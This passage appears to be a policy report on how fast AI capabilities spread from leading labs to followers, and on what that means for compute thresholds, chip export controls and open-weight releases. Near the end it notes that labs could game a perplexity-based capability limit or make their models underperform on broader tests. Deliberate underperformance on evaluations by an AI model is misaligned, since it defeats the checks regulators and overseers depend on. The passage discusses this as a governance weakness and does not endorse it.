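According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader keeps its advantage longer if it keeps increasing its spending, keeps its best methods secret or designs its own chips. They add that the advantage is worth more where a small edge decides the whole outcome, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, and where a capability appears suddenly above some threshold, which gives the leader a temporary monopoly.

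The leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is sometimes technical, because a model has already learned everything it can from its data, but more often it is practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. Near a ceiling, followers keep improving while the leader has no useful improvements left to make. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect. Even then, a leader may keep its customers by building the model into products they already use, or use its larger stock of chips to run many more copies of the model.

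### The model against the record since 2023

Actors have mostly gained capabilities in the order the model predicts. Large investors built GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview first, and others followed. Both effects also appear in prices. *The Price of Progress* found that open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had most of the highest scores. The price of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell.

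Practical ceilings also seem to be real, judging by how many OpenRouter customers use cheap open-weight models for simple jobs.

At least among released models, the gap between leaders and followers did not widen, although Pilz and colleagues thought growing investment and secret methods would widen it. Both trends continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Yet open-weight models were still only about three to seven months behind on most tests in 2026. If costs fall tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that the leaders were spending only two to four times as much as their followers. Smaller companies such as Z.ai almost certainly spend far less than a quarter of what OpenAI does, so they must have had help that the formula leaves out, most likely from distillation and from knowing which methods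 worked.

The assumption that actors can use only the models they train themselves held up worst, as Pilz and colleagues had warned it might. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Even if costs fell tenfold a year from its release, a matching run would have cost nearly $2 million in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a free download.

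## Which assumptions behind compute-based governance does the record support?

Chips are easier to control than training methods, which an employee can carry across a border in their head. Training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. Governments have therefore tried to regulate AI through computing power, using compute thresholds, which impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations, and export controls, which limit who can buy the chips. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes a well-known description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

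Compute thresholds and chip controls both depend on forecasts about replication. A threshold protects people only while training a dangerous model takes that much compute, and chip controls slow a rival only if the rival can't make up for the shortage in some other way.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
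| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

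California and New York mostly require disclosure. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's original law also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

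New York lawmakers also removed a clause on distillation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The final definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses only the threshold of 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a distilled model is still covered if its own training passes the threshold, but the teacher model's compute doesn't count. The old clause would not have covered low-cost distillations such as Sky-T1, which cost about $450 to fine-tune, and s1, which cost about $20.

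President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Federal law may yet replace the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

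The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. The government restricted the H800 in October 2023. It has also loosened the rules at times. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is stronger than the H800, to approved Chinese customers, but not its newest chips.

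### What three years do to a threshold

If the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls threefold a year, one that took 10^25 operations will take 10^25 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later. That is slightly more than GPT-3 used. At the price per operation implied by DeepSeek's reported figures for V3, the training run would cost about $630,000.

The compute needed to replicate a model depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. If it improves 1.57-fold a year, the lowest published estimate, a training run that first took 10^25 operations still takes 2.6 × 10^24 after three years. If it improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the same run takes 10^22.

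Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. The table starts both trends at 10^25.

| Year | Compute to match the year-0 model | Compute for the largest new run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can help people make a particular weapon. The law covers the first such model. A year later, another developer can build an equivalent with a third of the compute, and the law doesn't cover it. The legislature could lower the threshold each year, but by year 3 the law would cover models on the scale of GPT-3, and Epoch AI had counted at least 127 models above 10^23 FLOP by October 2024.

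A threshold doesn't have this problem if its purpose is to catch the newest models, whose capabilities are still unknown. Leading developers put their efficiency gains into better models and keep making their training runs larger, so every new frontier model easily exceeds the threshold. But the threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer new. By April 2026, people expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

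France and Germany had already pushed to raise the EU threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made a review a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would leave regulators with fewer ordinary models to check, but more of the followers' models would also fall below it.

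GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 show that the compute needed for a given capability can fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, 21 months later, or a fall of just under threefold a year. V3 was also the better model, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 probably fell faster than that. V3 and R1 each used only about a third of the compute at which the EU's duties for systemic risk begin.

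The Commission can designate a smaller model if its scientific panel raises an alert. Otherwise, Kembery points out, developers below the threshold decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release, with no commonly accepted standard to follow.

### Does training compute track capability?

The record largely supports the assumption that, among models of the same generation, those trained with more compute are more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that more compute in initial training was still improving models.

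*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of thresholds. Heim and Koessler argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. Behavioural tests, by contrast, can't be run until a model exists. But they wanted to use compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve scrutiny. Evaluations would then determine what precautions a developer should take.

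In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She noted, for example, that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon-180B. By the six-operations rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly five times the 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B, which came out only seven months later. Hooker recommended thresholds that move as models change, along with other measures of risk.

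Newer models strengthen Hooker's case. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting on a general index. Its pre-training would have reached 10^25 operations only with about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished just behind the best American models on many benchmarks, and its pre-training would have passed California's threshold only with about 160 trillion tokens. These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which could add a lot of compute, but Qwen3.5 27B may well have stayed below 10^25 operations and Kimi K3 below California's threshold.

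Late stages of training can also change a model greatly while adding little to total training compute. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold with less than 4% as many chip hours as V3 had taken, so a regulator who looked only at total operations would hardly have noticed the difference. Thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a growing source of improvement.

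Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether it works as a first filter. The answer depends on which mistakes matter, because an evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, while a dangerous model that it misses may never be evaluated. Such misses are unlikely among the largest general models, so Heim and Koessler's defence of the filter is well supported there. They are already common among the models that follow months later.

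The filter also works badly for specialised models. Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that a model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help someone develop a bioweapon, even if the model took little compute to train. Biden's separate, lower threshold for biological models was a reasonable response, but it ended when the order was revoked.

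### How many companies would a regulator have to watch?

Very few companies develop the most capable AI models. In late October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the best models on Epoch AI's general index, within three points of each other. New entrants would need enormous sums and experienced staff to join them.

Many more developers are a year or so behind the frontier than at it. By the end of 2024, at least 11 developers had trained models with about as much compute as GPT-4, and by June 2025 there were more than 30 models at that scale. A regulator who wanted to supervise everyone able to build a GPT-4 would therefore have had only a few developers to supervise in 2023 but many two years later.

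Writing in July 2024, Kembery expected the list to keep growing. Citing a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Kembery projected that the cost of training to a fixed level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, so that by 2029 matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. It is too early to check the 2029 figure, but the projected rate works out to about fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would have dropped to about $3.5 million by the time DeepSeek released V3, whose final run cost $5.6 million. The two prices come from different accounting methods and V3 was the better model, but the projection was close enough to take seriously.

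Counting developers also leaves out everyone who downloads a model. Kembery calls the older way of thinking about AI "Big Compute", in which publishing an expensive model's weights and design would be "financial suicide" or would at least help competitors. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published the weights of expensive models since 2023. The assumption that only a few companies can build the best models still holds, but it no longer implies that only a few people can have one soon afterwards.

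### Is the head start long enough?

Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that capabilities will spread. They want governments to oversee the largest investors because those investors usually discover new dangers first. Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up the "critical period". In that time, a government can evaluate the model and warn the people at risk, while the leading company uses its better model to build defences.

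The best evidence that overseeing or restricting a leader can gain useful time comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave some defenders early access to the model, and they had about five months to look for vulnerabilities before an open-weight model came close to matching it.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show that attackers can use the time in between. A browser that updates itself can be safe within days, but hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years may still be vulnerable when the critical period ends.

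In biology, a few months would probably be too short. Even at record speed, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Heim and Pilz warn that some areas of biotechnology may heavily favour the attacker, even if the defender has a better AI model. They recommend that governments act early on such capabilities and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of compute.

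Governments also need to know when the period starts. Large developers covered by the state laws must usually send regulators a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to Cooley. These summaries would help if a company keeps a dangerous model private for a long time, but if followers are only about three months behind, a summary could arrive when a similar model is nearly ready for download. The laws' faster deadlines, such as New York's 72 hours, apply to safety incidents, not to the discovery of a new capability.

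### Running costs and withheld weights

Writing for Rethink Priorities in 2022, Cottier advised concentrating on development, where the barriers were higher, and added that developers were in the best position to deploy their models anyway. Cottier thought compute deserved more attention than data or algorithms because it seemed easiest to govern and would remain crucial. Cottier also wanted developers to stop publishing large new datasets and to privately discuss the risks of revealing important methods.

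Running costs are more plausible as a second barrier to large-scale use, which takes many expensive machines. A cloud company can refuse a customer who wants to run a huge fraud campaign.

Running costs are a much lower barrier to a single serious attack, such as a $46 attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack or a $1,000 Firefox exploit. Cottier was therefore right to put development first, but a government that can't stop development elsewhere can't count on running costs to limit the use of the resulting models.

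The record better supports the assumption that developers can keep model weights private. Apart from possible secret thefts, weights have stayed private when companies kept the only copies, so security rules for leading developers are worthwhile. Those rules don't stop a follower from building an equivalent model and publishing it.

### Planning for models that anyone can download

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident.

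They propose a tiered system. A developer would assess a model's risks before release, and how openly it could share the model would depend on the evidence that it had reduced those risks. Some models could go to everyone and others only to people with a good reason to use them. This is more sensible than treating all open models alike, because the most downloaded ones differ about 400-fold in size.

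A tiered system works only if it covers the developer who would otherwise publish first. European or American rules about downloads would not have kept Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China. Such rules could delay releases by the companies they cover. That delay is useful when one of those companies is the only source of a capability, but less so when a Chinese equivalent is a month away.

Kembery argues that governments should plan for proliferation as well as try to slow it. The dissertation describes five trends that weaken compute governance: small models, hidden models, better use of finished models, decentralised training and open weights. In response, Kembery proposes, among other measures, controlling access to important data and algorithms, overseeing scattered compute and improving information security. Kembery acknowledges that such measures could be intrusive and that overregulation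 raises ethical problems of its own.

Small models, open weights and improvements after training have become important since 2024, as Kembery expected. Hidden and decentralised training have mattered much less so far. None of the models that caught up with GPT-4, o1 or Mythos is known to have been trained on hidden hardware or on many linked home computers. A successfully hidden model would not appear in the record, but developers who are catching up have had little reason to hide when they can train below the threshold or publish from another country.

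### Has the chip shortage slowed China?

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

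At seven per cent, the American site has about 14 times as much capacity. If developers' budgets differed by the same factor, the simple lag formula would put Chinese models far behind.

| Annual fall in the cost of a capability | Lag with a 14-fold difference in compute |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 29 months |
| Tenfold | 14 months |
| Sixtyfold | 8 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot released its weights. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, the formula gives a 64-day lag only if the leader used about 1.5 times as much compute. Something else, probably published research and distillation, must have made up for most of the difference in compute. Comparing data centres is also a poor way to estimate the compute used for one model, because developers rarely use an entire site for a single training run, and Chinese companies can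 split their work between sites or rent chips abroad.

Supporters of export controls can reasonably reply that Chinese models would be even better without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A chip shortage can reduce how many experiments a company runs and how many customers it serves, and the lag in benchmark scores doesn't measure either. The restriction on H800s also came too late to stop DeepSeek's V3, because Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until October 2023.

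Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that the real test of chip controls would come later, when building AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. On this view, the United States could gain a decisive lead within a few years even though the lag is short today. The argument could be right, but the forecast then becomes that controls will slow followers only once training runs are large enough, and supporters should specify that size.

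The compute gap is good evidence that China is short of large clusters, and the controls have probably contributed to the shortage. The evidence that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind is weak. If the controls were increasingly effective, the lag should have grown as training runs got larger and China's stock of older Nvidia chips aged. General measures show little sustained growth in the lag, and it probably narrowed on the UK institute's cyber tests. It is impossible to tell how much wider the lag would have been without changes in the rules and in distillation.

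### Limiting ability instead

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

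A limit on ability doesn't go out of date as a limit of 10^25 operations does, because it would still apply if a developer reached it with 3.7 × 10^23. Perplexity also has an advantage over most tests: scaling formulas let a developer estimate it before a large run begins, which preserves some of the early warning that Heim and Koessler valued in compute.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

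The history of reasoning models supports Kaplan's objection. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to find correct answers, not to predict ordinary text, so a perplexity limit could miss a gain like the one in its mathematics score. A laboratory near the limit would have a strong reason to stop improving the base model and put its compute into reinforcement learning. It could also make its finished model slightly worse at predicting text without making it less useful. A broader set of tests would be harder to game, but developers could make their models underperform on those too.

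The agreement would also need to include companies behind the leaders. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped at a limit while Moonshot and Z.ai continued, the followers could reach that limit within a few months. They might then slow down, since they would have no stronger model to distil and no leader to show them what works, but they would be the ones deciding whether to go further.
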